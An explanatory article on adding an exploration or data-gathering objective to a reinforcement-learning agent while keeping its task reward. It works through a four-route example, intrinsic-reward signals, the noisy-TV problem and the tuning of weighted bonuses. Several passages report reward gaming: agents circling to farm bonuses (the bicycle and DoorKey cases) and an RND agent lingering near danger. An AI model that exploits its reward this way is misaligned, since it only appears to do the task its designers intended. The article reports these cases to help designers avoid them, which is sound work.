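# Giving a reinforcement-learning agent a second objective without changing its task reward, and how this differs from multi-objective reinforcement learning

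## A task reward, a second objective and a worked example

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. The score that defines the agent's task is the task reward, written R. Designers often have a second objective, something they want from the agent that R does not measure, such as visiting places where its sensors would pick up useful data or being more willing to try unfamiliar actions. The problem is how to pursue this objective while still judging the agent by R in the end.

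The obvious way to give an agent a second objective is to add it to the reward, but that can change which behaviour the agent learns. Multi-objective reinforcement learning makes the reward a vector, with one number for each objective. Other methods keep the second objective out of the reward and influence the agent in another way. Authors use the phrase "the task reward is unchanged" for quite different arrangements, so a good part of choosing or judging a method is working out what the phrase means for that method.

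### A robot with two jobs

*External Model Motivated Agents* (Bhagat, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why someone would want to add a second objective. An autonomous robot digs for minerals underground, and its sensor readings also train a separate model that estimates where the temperature is safe for people. Heat endangers people at much lower temperatures than it endangers the robot, so temperature may have no effect on the mining reward, but it matters a great deal to anyone who relies on the model when deciding whether to enter a tunnel.

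When the robot moves to a deeper level, temperatures follow a different pattern and the safety model becomes wrong in places. The model needs readings from the spots where its estimates are least certain, but the best digging route may not pass near them. The safety model learns from whatever data the robot brings back, and nothing in an ordinary reinforcement-learning system directs the robot to collect the data that would help.

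Bhagat and colleagues distinguish this problem from multi-objective reinforcement learning because, they argue, improving the safety model is not itself a reinforcement-learning task. This is partly right, since the mine supplies no reward for each gain in the model's accuracy. But a designer can score each place by how much a reading there would help. This score is an interest signal, and a multi-objective method could use it as a second reward. The difference between the two approaches therefore depends more on how the designer uses the score than on the problem.

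### The basic terms

At each step the agent is in a state (the robot's position, for instance), takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either the action to take or a probability for each possible action.

The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. The reward at step n is multiplied by γ^(n−1), where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, for example, the reward at step 3 is multiplied by 0.81. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, so several policies can be optimal at once.

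A value function gives the expected return from a state, or from taking an action in a state, if the agent follows a given policy from then on. The agent usually has to estimate this function from experience, and the critic is the part of the system that does so. Actor-critic methods learn a policy (the actor) and a critic together.

An on-policy method learns only from steps that the current policy has recently taken. An off-policy method can also learn from steps that a different policy took, and it typically stores old experience in a replay buffer and reuses it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes PPO (proximal policy optimisation) as on-policy and DQN (deep Q-network) and SAC (soft actor-critic) as off-policy. It describes on-policy training as usually more stable and off-policy training as needing less data. If a second objective sends the agent to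 different places, it changes the data the agent collects, and an on-policy learner has no other data to learn from.

### Four routes to one goal

Suppose an agent starts from a fixed place and has to reach a goal. It receives a task reward of 10 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and no task reward for any other step. The discount factor is 0.9. Four routes lead to the goal, and three of them pass a point of interest on the second step. The environment and the policies are deterministic, so choosing a policy means choosing a route.

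| Route | Steps to the goal | Interest of the point it passes | Task return | Discounted interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | none | 8.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 7.29 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.0 | 6.561 | 0.9 |

On route 1 the task rewards are 0, 0 and 10, so the task return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Route 4 takes two more steps, so its reward of 10 is multiplied by 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. The last column applies the same discount to the interest signal, so a point on step 2 is multiplied by 0.9. Sharing the discount is a convention that lets the two columns be added together, though a temperature reading may be just as useful on the second step as on the first.

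Routes 1 and 2 tie for the best task return, so an agent can collect 0.27 of interest without losing any of it. Collecting more interest than that lowers the task return. Each extra step cuts the remaining return by a tenth, so route 3 gives 90% of the best achievable return and route 4 gives 81%.

The example also shows how on-policy and off-policy learning differ. Suppose the agent always travels route 4, because somebody wants data from it, while its critic learns from R alone. An on-policy critic will settle on a value of 6.561 for the starting state, which is correct for that behaviour but does not reflect the 8.1 available elsewhere. An off-policy learner can learn the 8.1 even if the agent mostly travels route 4, provided its data include enough steps along route 1 or route 2.

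A real mine is more complicated than this example. A place's interest falls as the safety model learns from it, the robot has to find the routes before it can compare them, and repeated trips along the same route rarely turn out the same.

### Three things "unchanged" can mean

Taken literally, the phrase means that the learning algorithm receives exactly the task reward, R, after each step, and the second objective has its effect elsewhere, for example on which actions the agent tries. Bhagat and colleagues describe their framework as working "without any changes to the agent's rewards". Their main method does keep the interest signal out of the reward, but the skill-learning algorithm in their experiments adds its own reward to R for behaving in distinguishable ways. To know whether the learner receives exactly R, a reader has to check every term in the sum, including those unrelated to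 the second objective.

Keeping R exact fixes the input to learning but doesn't guarantee a high task return. The agent on route 4 receives R unchanged, and its task return is still 19% below the best. Bhagat and colleagues expected some loss on the task, since their agent pursues two aims that may compete.

A designer may instead mean that adding a bonus to the learner's reward R leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The bonus is the interest signal multiplied by a weight β, or some corrected version of that product. It is optimality-preserving if every policy that is optimal for R is also optimal for R plus the bonus, and no other policy is.

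Ordinary bonuses carry no such guarantee. Forbes and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, warn that a secondary reward term may alter the set of optimal policies, with unintended and possibly harmful consequences. In the four-route example, routes 1 and 2 tie under R, but any positive weight on the interest signal makes route 2 the only optimal route. The property is strict enough to rule out even this change, which doesn't lower the task return. The best-known bonuses that have the property are potential-based, meaning that their total does not depend on the route the agent takes. The conversion methods that *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews work, roughly, by subtracting the accumulated bonus at the last step of an episode. The total bonus is then zero on every route, so only the task return determines which routes are optimal.

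In the loosest sense, the task reward R is unchanged if the designer still scores the finished agent on R, even though the agent trains on a different reward. Suppose the training reward is R plus three times the interest signal. The four routes are then worth 8.1, 8.91, 8.64 and 9.261 to the agent. An agent that learns well will take route 4 and score 6.561 on R, which is 1.539 less than a purely task-driven agent would score. A loss of task reward caused by the second objective is called interference. Evaluating on R doesn't prevent interference, but it makes the loss visible if someone also knows the purely task-driven agent's score.

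### Sorting methods by what they do to R

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sorts methods into four classes by how they relate to the task reward, R. A method can add a term to R, replace it, redistribute or relabel it, or leave it alone and act on another part of the learning system. Bahrpeyma presents the classes as the review's own analytical tool and warns against reading them as the field's vocabulary. They make it fairly easy to tell here which meaning of "unchanged" a method can claim.

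A method leaves R alone if its learner receives exactly R. Such a method may change how the agent chooses actions, how the algorithm computes policy updates, or the sequence of tasks that the agent practises. One of Bahrpeyma's examples is policy shaping, which uses human feedback as advice about which action is right and never adds it to the reward. The theorems about reward bonuses do not apply to these methods, because these methods add no bonus.

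Reward shaping, in the strict sense, means adding a term to R. Examples include exploration bonuses for novel states and potential-based bonuses. In the general scheme Bahrpeyma describes, the agent trains on the task reward plus the extra term but is evaluated on the task reward alone. Every method in this class therefore keeps R as the measure of success, and some also leave the best policies unchanged. The invariance theorems apply directly only to this class, and only to bonuses that meet the theorems' conditions.

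Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually replaces R with a reward supplied by a model of people's preferences. R is also replaced when a language model writes a new reward program and the agent trains on that. If a separate task reward exists, it can still be used to measure success. Often there is none, so the method has no task reward to leave unchanged. Bahrpeyma notes that preserving the original optimum is undefined in such a case unless an explicit construction ties the substitute to the original.

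Redistribution and relabelling are harder to classify. A redistribution method keeps an episode's total reward the same but spreads it differently over the steps, as when a single score for a finished text becomes a series of scores for its words. With discounting, an equal total does not ensure an equal ranking. If the goal's 10 arrived on step 2 of every route in the example, all four routes would be worth 9 and the short ones would lose their advantage. A redistribution method therefore needs its own proof that the best policies remain the best. Bahrpeyma reports one method that has such a proof, based on an equivalence with potential-based shaping. Relabelling scores a past attempt as though the agent had been aiming at whatever it achieved, which does not generally preserve even the episode's total.

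### Which meaning suits which purpose

The four classes describe mechanisms, but a designer starts from a purpose. Bahrpeyma's review is mostly about helping an agent learn a task whose reward is rare or late. An agent that has never reached the goal has no task reward to learn from, and a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places may get it there sooner. The designer doesn't need the bonus to affect the agent's behaviour after it has learned the task, so an optimality-preserving bonus suits this purpose well. In Bahrpeyma's account, a designer who uses potential-based shaping takes R to be the correct objective already and only wants to make it easier to reach.

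The guarantee concerns the policies the agent should eventually learn. Bahrpeyma finds that theory has much less to offer on whether a bonus helps the agent learn them faster. A bonus can leave the best policies unchanged without speeding up learning at all.

The mining robot's designer instead wants a robot that keeps passing informative places for as long as the safety model needs readings, which may be long after the robot has mastered digging. A bonus that preserves the best policies nearly defeats this purpose, because when learning is complete, routes 1 and 2 still tie and routes 3 and 4 still lose, as they did without the bonus. The agent may take route 2, but the bonus gives it no lasting reason to prefer it to route 1.

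A lasting change in behaviour requires one of the other two arrangements. Either the learner receives exactly R and something outside the reward steers the agent, or the training reward changes and R serves as the measure of success. Both can produce route 2, which loses no task return. Both can also produce route 3 or route 4, and then someone has to decide whether the extra interest justifies losing 10% or 19% of the task return. Someone still has to make that decision if the learner receives R unchanged, but the critic's estimates then stay in units of task reward, so the designer can see how much task return a detour loses without first subtracting a bonus.

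Some designers want the unusual behaviour only while the agent is collecting data, and the best task behaviour afterwards. Giving the learner exactly R can work for them too, but this depends heavily on the learner. An off-policy learner can learn the best route from data gathered on detours, if the data cover that route. An on-policy learner that has seen only route 4 will need to train on the short routes as well.

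## Choosing a signal for what is worth visiting

The interest values 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 in the four-route example were assumptions. In a real system, either a designer gives each place a fixed score or the agent computes scores from its own experience. A bonus based on a score computed this way is an intrinsic reward.

A fixed list needs a designer who already knows which places matter. The scores do not change as the agent learns, so they are easy to check and learn from. But the point on route 4 still scores 1.0 on the thousandth visit, even though another temperature reading adds almost nothing to the safety model by then. The designer also has to write a new list for every environment. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) gives this lack of scalability as a reason for letting agents generate rewards themselves.

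### Five signals an agent can compute

The simplest signal is based on a visit count. It equals 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a place, so it is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The agent only needs to recognise places it has visited before. This is hard with camera images because almost every image is new, so designers then use pseudo-counts, which estimate N from a probability model of the observations. The signal falls with every visit, even if the agent learned nothing there.

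Prediction error is ‖f(s, a) − s′‖, the distance between the next state s′ and the one that a model f predicted from state s and action a. If the model predicts 30 degrees and the sensor reads 34, the signal is |30 − 34| = 4. The agent has to learn this model, and the signal falls as the model improves, but any randomness in the outcome keeps it from falling to zero.

Random network distillation (RND; Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses an easier prediction problem. Two neural networks receive the current observation x. The target network f keeps its random initial weights, and the agent trains a predictor f̂ to match the target's output. The signal is the predictor's squared error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². If the target outputs (0.2, 0.8) and the predictor outputs (0.5, 0.4), the signal is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. The method needs only observations, not a model of what actions do. The signal falls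 as the agent collects similar observations, so it behaves much like a visit count that also works on images.

Information gain is the agent's uncertainty before an observation minus its uncertainty afterwards, usually measured in bits. If four temperature maps are equally likely and a reading rules out two of them, the gain is log₂4 − log₂2 = 1 bit. This signal requires the most knowledge, because the agent must have a set of possible worlds and a probability for each. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove that information gain falls to zero as data accumulate, if the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the true dynamics. They point out that prediction error has no such guarantee.

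Computing exact information gain is rarely practical with neural networks. A common substitute is to train several models, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. If three models predict 28, 30 and 32 degrees, the variance of their predictions is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 ≈ 2.7. Bhagat and colleagues similarly measure how much one network's predictions vary between runs with random parts switched off.

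Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its next state. It is the maximum of I(A; S′), the information that the agent's action A carries about the next state S′, over all ways of choosing the action. If two actions reliably lead to two different states, empowerment is log₂2 = 1 bit, and if both lead to the same state it is 0. To calculate it, the agent needs to know how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The agent's estimate of empowerment may change as it learns, but the true value depends only on the environment, so it does not fall as a state becomes familiar.

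### The noisy-television problem

An agent that maximises prediction error may never leave a screen that shows white noise, because nothing it has seen helps it predict the next image and the error stays high. In the terms of *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), watching the screen adds no value of information, despite the high error. Prediction error combines uncertainty that more data would reduce (epistemic uncertainty) with randomness that no data can remove (aleatoric uncertainty).

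Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, built a small version of the problem in which the noise level is easy to calculate. Each cell of a 30 × 30 grid shows an image of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, a cell always shows the same image, and in the other half, it shows a new random image on every visit. The best prediction for a random pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the error on a random image cannot settle below √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07. Agents explored for 35,000 steps with different signals while a model learned from what they saw. Bhaskara and Wang then measured the model's error on the learnable half.

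| Signal | Average final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND applied to the image | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Drop in prediction error after one update | 2.94 |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 |
| RND applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus a learned noise level | 1.86 |

A model that predicted 0.5 for every pixel would score 7.07, so the prediction-error agent's model had learned essentially nothing about the half it could have learned. Visit counts also did worse than no signal, though Bhaskara and Wang note that a random walk is a strong competitor on a grid without obstacles.

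The two RND results differ only in the input. Burda and colleagues argued that RND avoids the problem because the target's output is a fixed function of the observation, so there is no randomness to predict. This helps when random events lead to familiar observations, such as a coin showing heads or tails, but not when each burst of noise is a new observation, because the predictor has never trained on it.

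The best signal in the table, Bhaskara and Wang's own, is the prediction error minus an estimate of the error that will remain after training. Before any learning, a model that predicts 0.5 everywhere has the same prediction error, 7.07, in both halves of the grid. Subtracting the remaining error, which is 7.07 in the random half and 0 in the other, leaves a signal of 0 in the random half and 7.07 in the other. The agent has to learn the remaining error too, but its estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the correct value by step 400.

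Tests in other environments suggest that ensembles resist noise fairly well, though not completely. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) added noise that depended on the agent's actions to three grid-world tasks. Methods without an ensemble fell to near-zero success rates, while two that used ensemble disagreement kept solving the tasks. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) used a simulated car with an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. Without that control, ensemble disagreement covered 91% of the possible states, and the paper's own signal, which rewards recent improvement in a model's predictions, covered 77%. With the control present, coverage fell to 61% for ensemble disagreement and 67% for the paper's signal.

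Another remedy is to measure prediction error only on features the agent's actions can affect. This filters out a television the agent cannot control. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that it fails if the agent holds the remote control. In the car experiment, where the agent could trigger the noise, this approach's coverage fell from 91% to 13%.

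### What the best policy for a signal would do

In these experiments, either the signal or the learning algorithm could cause poor exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) separates the two causes by considering what a policy would do if it maximised the signal exactly.

One way to compare policies is by the evidence they gather. Policy A is at least as good as policy B if A's record of actions and observations is enough to simulate the records B would have produced from the same starting point. The simulation may use random numbers, and A may collect data for longer than B. The simulated records must match B's probability distribution to any desired accuracy in every world the agent considers possible, without using knowledge of which world is real. If A can simulate B but B cannot simulate A, A strictly dominates B.

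The size of a mismatch is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Viteri and colleagues take the best possible simulator and measure its error in the world where it does worst.

The main example is a machine with a display and an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes, inspecting or playing. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Playing does not reveal this, but it keeps the display on, which shows a digit and a random colour after each button press. The agent already knows the rule behind the display and can hear the alarm in both modes.

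Inspecting strictly dominates playing. An agent that inspected can simulate the display with coin flips and copy the alarm observations from its own record. But an agent that played can't simulate the inspection result, because an alarm might still ring later, or never ring, however long it has been silent. It can do no better than guess, which gives an error of 1/2. More generally, an agent that inspects with probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2, however long it listens afterwards.

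Three familiar kinds of signal nevertheless have best policies that always skip inspection:

- The count signal rewards observations that have been rare so far. After inspection almost every observation is the same, while the active display keeps producing a mixture. Over 100 steps, inspecting earns at most 22 in total and playing can earn at least 24. Every best policy skips inspection in any run of 64 steps or more.
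- The prediction signal rewards surprise, −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave to what it then observed. Each random colour is worth −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, even though the agent knows perfectly well that the colours are coin flips. The dark display is worth nothing. Playing wins for every discount factor between 0 and 1.
- Empowerment is 1 bit whenever the agent can choose the next digit on the display, and 0 at the alarm steps in between. Playing therefore averages half a bit per step, and inspecting averages nothing. The agent keeps its control over the display but learns nothing about the alarm from it.

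In separate examples with only two possible worlds, Viteri and colleagues found similar failures for signals that reward varied states or behaviour, including the skill-learning objective DIAYN. They did not analyse RND.

### When rewarding changes in belief works

Information gain and Brier gain do better because they depend on what the agent believes about the world. Brier gain is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities of the possible worlds. With any discount factor below 1, the best policies for both signals always inspect the alarm.

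Without discounting, however, all policies score equally. Viteri and colleagues start the agent with a probability of one half that the alarm never rings, and make each possible ringing time half as likely as the one before. This gives the agent 2 bits of uncertainty, and if it plays and keeps listening, it eventually gains all of that information on average. Inspection only provides some of the information sooner, so a policy that skips inspection can also be optimal.

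Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain and Brier gain reward every strict improvement in exploration when the sets of possible worlds, actions and observations are finite and the agent gives every world a positive starting probability. These probabilities then have a smallest value, which limits how large a simulation's error can be in any one world when its average error is small. For example, if every world has a probability of at least 0.1, an average error of 0.01 means an error of at most 0.1 in any single world. There is no such limit for the alarm, because it has infinitely many possible ringing times, with probabilities that shrink towards zero.

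Some other measures of belief change fail even with finitely many worlds. Suppose an agent can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn only three of them, one at a time. With a discount factor of 0.9, information gain is 4 for learning all four bits and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 for learning three. If the signal is instead the sum of the absolute changes in probability, learning all four gives only 1.875, while learning three still gives 2.71. Under this signal, several small changes in belief can add up to more than one large change that conveys more information.

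All these results concern exactly optimal policies, not performance during training. An agent in training may inspect many times before it settles on playing, so its training data would include the answers. The alarm result also depends on judging policies by their worst case. After ten silent alarm checks, a playing agent can be about 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring, which may be good enough for a designer who cares about average error. In the two-world examples, the policy never gets the evidence it skipped, so those failures do not depend on the worst-case standard.

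The alarm environment has no task reward, so none of these failures comes from a conflict with a task. The signal itself can be a poor guide to what is worth visiting, and changing the weight β will not fix that. Suppose the point of interest on route 4 is a steam vent whose temperature varies randomly. Prediction error would stay high there, so the robot would keep visiting the vent and lose 1.539 in task return on every trip, while the safety model would hardly improve after the first few readings.

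### Checks before attaching a signal to an agent

A designer can find many of these problems before training a policy:

- Write down two behaviours, one of which clearly serves the second objective better, and add up the signal along each. Use the discount factor and episode length that the agent will use. If the worse behaviour scores higher, choose another signal. What counts as worse depends on the purpose: visit counts are a poor guide to useful readings but a reasonable one if the aim is simply to cover ground.
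- Compare the signal on a predictable transition and a random one. Hou and colleagues did this with images of handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to the same image and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Their signal fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. A method that estimates and subtracts the noise needed about 400, and a method based on how different each image was from earlier ones kept favouring the random digits.
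- Repeat the comparison with noise that the agent's own actions trigger, since a signal can pass the previous test and still fail this one.
- Try different inputs. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, switching RND from the image to the agent's position cut the final error from 6.84 to 2.22.
- Plot the signal's size over time and across places. Burda and colleagues divide theirs by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns to keep the scale steady. They also normalise the observations, because RND's fixed target network cannot adapt to their scale and its output may otherwise carry very little information.
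- If the signal is meant to improve a model, collect equal amounts of data from high-scoring places and from a random walk, train a copy of the model on each set, and compare their accuracy on places that neither set includes.

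## Adding a weighted bonus to the task reward

The usual way to give an agent a second objective is to add a weighted bonus to the task reward, so the agent trains on R + β × interest. The sum is still one number per step, so almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn from it. Other methods are worth their extra complexity only if they improve on this one.

### A small change in weight, a large change in route

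In the four-route example, suppose the agent can collect a point's interest only once per episode. Each route is then worth its task return plus β times its discounted interest.

| Route | Total | β = 1 | β = 2.4 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 8.1 + 0.27β | **8.37** | **8.748** | 8.775 | 9.45 |
| 3 | 7.29 + 0.45β | 7.74 | 8.37 | 8.415 | 9.54 |
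| 4 | 6.561 + 0.9β | 7.461 | 8.721 | **8.811** | **11.061** |

Route 4 has a higher total than route 2 when 6.561 + 0.9β exceeds 8.1 + 0.27β, or when β is above 1.539/0.63 ≈ 2.44. The best policy's task return then drops from 8.1 to 6.561, a loss of 19%. A designer who raises β gradually and watches the task return will see no loss at β = 2.4 and the whole loss at β = 2.5. Near the threshold, a small error in the critic can also determine which route the agent takes, because the two totals differ by only 0.027 at β = 2.4.

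Route 3 is not the best route for any value of β. It beats route 2 only if β is above 0.81/0.18 = 4.5, and it beats route 4 only if β is below 0.729/0.45 = 1.62. A designer who would accept a 10% loss but not a 19% loss therefore cannot get route 3 with any weight. Weighted sums can miss such compromises in other problems too, and researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have studied why.

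### Bonuses the agent can collect repeatedly

Now suppose the agent receives the interest on every visit, and that it can leave route 4's point and return in two steps. If it does this forever, it visits the point on steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. The discounted interest is 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74, and the task return is 0. Circling beats route 2 when 4.74β > 8.1 + 0.27β, which means β > 8.1/4.47 ≈ 1.81.

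This failure starts at a lower weight than the switch to route 4, and the agent loses the whole task return. It also has no reason to stop after a few laps, because it faces the same choice each time it returns to the point, and if one more lap is worthwhile, the next one is too.

An agent that gives more weight to future rewards is easier to trap. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, endless circling is worth 49.7β, while route 2's task return rises only to 9.80, so the threshold for β falls to about 0.20.

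Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe a well-known case of circling in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. In early experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles near the start, because on each lap it earned a reward for the stretch towards the goal and rode back without being penalised. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, cites this work as an example of the "reward bugs" that hand-made bonuses can introduce.

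Designers still make this mistake, and so do language models. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write bonuses for DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One bonus added 0.02 to the reward for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes.

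A novelty bonus shrinks as the agent repeats itself, which should make it safer, but it can still reward danger because some dangerous experiences stay rare. Burda and colleagues trained an agent with their RND bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in rooms full of traps and enemies. Once the agent had collected the rewards it could get reliably, it tended to stay near danger, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull that would kill it on contact. Such moments remained novel because they were hard to reach and survive, so the agent had seen relatively few of them. In one episode, Burda and colleagues matched eight spikes in the bonus to narrow escapes from an enemy and four to the loss of a life.

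### Tuning and normalising

Researchers can tune β to address this, but a good value in one environment is a poor guide to a good value in another. If the goal in the example gave a reward of 1 instead of 10, both thresholds would be a tenth as large. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) lists published weights from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 100 for two exploration bonuses. The range is this wide partly because some researchers rescale the bonus before weighting it and others do not.

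Wang and colleagues tried three weights for RND on a small and a larger version of DoorKey. The table shows the average success rate over ten runs.

| Weight | DoorKey 5 × 5 | DoorKey 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 99.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Tuning produced a weight that did no harm on the small grid, where the agent did not need a bonus. The agent did need help on the larger grid, but none of the three weights provided it. A hand-made bonus for steps such as picking up the key raised the success rate there to 100%, so the problem was the original bonus signal more than its weight.

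Normalising bonuses puts them on a common scale, so one value of β is more likely to suit several environments. *Adventurer* (Liu and Liu, 2025) subtracts the bonus's running average, adds the average task reward, and divides by the bonus's standard deviation. For example, if the bonus has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the average task reward is 0.1, a raw bonus of 7 becomes (7 − 5 + 0.1)/2 = 1.05.

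The designer still has to choose β, and normalising can keep a novelty bonus from fading as it naturally would. If every prediction error halves and the standard deviation is computed from recent data, the divisor halves too, so the bonus stays the same size.

### Reducing the weight during training

If the bonus is only meant to help the agent learn, the designer can reduce β over time. If β falls steadily from 3 to 0 over 1,000 episodes and the agent can collect each point's interest once per episode, route 4 is best for the first 186 episodes and route 2 is best after that. When β reaches 0, routes 1 and 2 tie again. Reducing β to 0 therefore does not suit the mining robot, which needs a lasting reason to visit informative places.

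The timing also matters. If β falls before the agent has found the goal, the bonus shrinks while the agent still needs it. If β falls late, an on-policy agent that has been travelling route 4 has little time left to learn the shorter routes. Some methods for fading out a bonus guarantee something about the final policy, but a schedule chosen by hand does not.

### Separate critics for the two rewards

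An agent can also learn one critic for the task reward and another for the bonus, then add their estimates. If both use the same discount factor and treat the end of an episode the same way, the sum equals the estimate of a single accurate critic. At β = 3, route 4 is worth 6.561 + 2.7 = 9.261 with one critic or two. Burda and colleagues expected two critics to learn better even when the discount factors and the treatment of episode endings matched, but a single critic did slightly better.

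Separate critics are useful when the two rewards need different treatment, such as heavier discounting of the bonus. With a discount factor of 0.5 for interest only, endless circling at β = 3 is worth 0.67 × 3 = 2, down from 14.2 with the shared discount factor of 0.9. Route 2 is worth 8.1 + 0.45 = 8.55 and becomes the best choice. The drawback is that distant places barely count. A point on step 10 keeps only 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.2% of its interest.

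The critics can also treat the end of a game differently. Burda and colleagues counted future bonuses across games, because an agent that loses all future bonuses when it dies may become too cautious to explore. They counted task rewards only within a single game, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and start again. Counting bonuses across games helped the agent find more rooms, but its average score was about the same.

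Liu and Liu use the two critics to compute two advantages. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. They add β times the bonus advantage to the task advantage and update the policy on the sum. The designer can read the expected task return directly from the task critic, although an on-policy critic still reflects only the routes the agent takes. The designer also still has to choose β, because the policy is updated on a weighted sum.

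### When a bonus helps learning

The arithmetic above assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its training reward, but many designers add a bonus to help the agent find the goal at all. With such a bonus, Burda and colleagues' best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which many earlier agents had rarely scored.

An early comparison, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), suggested that such gains did not carry over easily. It tested several bonuses on Atari games with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, so that only the bonus differed. The newer bonuses gave no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or on the group of seven games known to be hard to explore. On easier games, bonuses sometimes did worse than ε-greedy exploration, which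 occasionally takes a random action. Burda and colleagues had used PPO, so a bonus that works with one algorithm may not work with another.

More recent experiments also show that bonuses can hurt performance. Wang and colleagues ran RND with an untuned weight of 0.1 on nine grid-world tasks. The agent did worse with the bonus than without it on seven tasks, and never succeeded either way on the other two. On FourRooms, where the agent searches four connected rooms for a goal, the success rate was 27.2% without the bonus and 6.1% with it.

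Malegaonkar and colleagues show more clearly when to expect a bonus to help. Their agents had to find an invisible path by trial and error. A wrong step sent them back to the start, so they had to explore and then remember what they had found. One of the bonuses, E3B, rewards observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode.

When agents received the task reward only at the goal, adding the E3B bonus raised the success rate of one agent with a good memory from 0.17 to 0.63. An agent without memory could not use what it discovered, so its success rate fell from 0.06 to almost zero. When the task reward also rewarded each step of progress along the path, the bonus lowered the average success rate of the agents with memory from 0.486 to 0.386, because it distracted them from a task reward that was already guiding them well.

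How often the agent receives a reward matters less than what it learns from the reward. In another version of the task, Malegaonkar and colleagues gave the agent a small reward for returning to squares it already knew. This reward was frequent but useless, and without a bonus no agent with memory succeeded more than 7% of the time. With the E3B bonus, the two best agents did about as well as they had when the reward came only at the goal.

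A bonus can help even when it is smaller than the penalty that discourages exploration. Malegaonkar and colleagues added a small penalty for stepping off the path, which the best policy never incurs. Without a bonus, the agents learned to stay where it was safe and never reached the goal in 20 million steps. A second bonus, NovelD, averaged only 0.3 times the penalty, but agents trained with it first reached the goal within 10,000 steps in the runs examined.

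### When no weight can change the best policy

Malegaonkar and colleagues also prove that, for one of their tasks, certain bonuses leave the best policies unchanged at any weight. In this task, the agent sees a sequence of k symbols and has to repeat it in reverse order, and the episode ends at the first mistake. The result holds for any bonus that is never negative and depends only on what the agent has observed so far.

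The agent's actions cannot change which symbols it sees, only how long the episode lasts. An agent that gets more symbols right therefore makes the same observations as one that fails earlier, followed by some extra ones, so it collects at least as much bonus. If each correct symbol also raises the task return, the policy that gets everything right maximizes both the task return and the bonus, and there is no trade-off for β to control.

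The second condition can fail if the reward comes only at the end of the episode. Suppose the agent receives τ/k at the end for τ correct symbols. One more correct symbol increases the reward but delays it by a step, so it is worthwhile only if γ(τ + 1) > τ. This is strictest for the last symbol, which requires γ > (k − 1)/k. The ten-symbol task therefore requires a discount factor above 0.9, and the experiments used one. No bonus changed the success rate by more than 0.08.

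The proposition covers only this task, but the reasoning behind it gives a general test. A bonus leaves the best policies unchanged at every weight exactly when all the task-optimal policies collect the same expected bonus and no other policy collects more. The four-route example fails both conditions because route 2 collects more interest than route 1, and route 4 collects more than either. A bonus is likely to fail the test whenever the second objective requires the agent to take actions the task doesn't need.

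### Bonuses in language-model training

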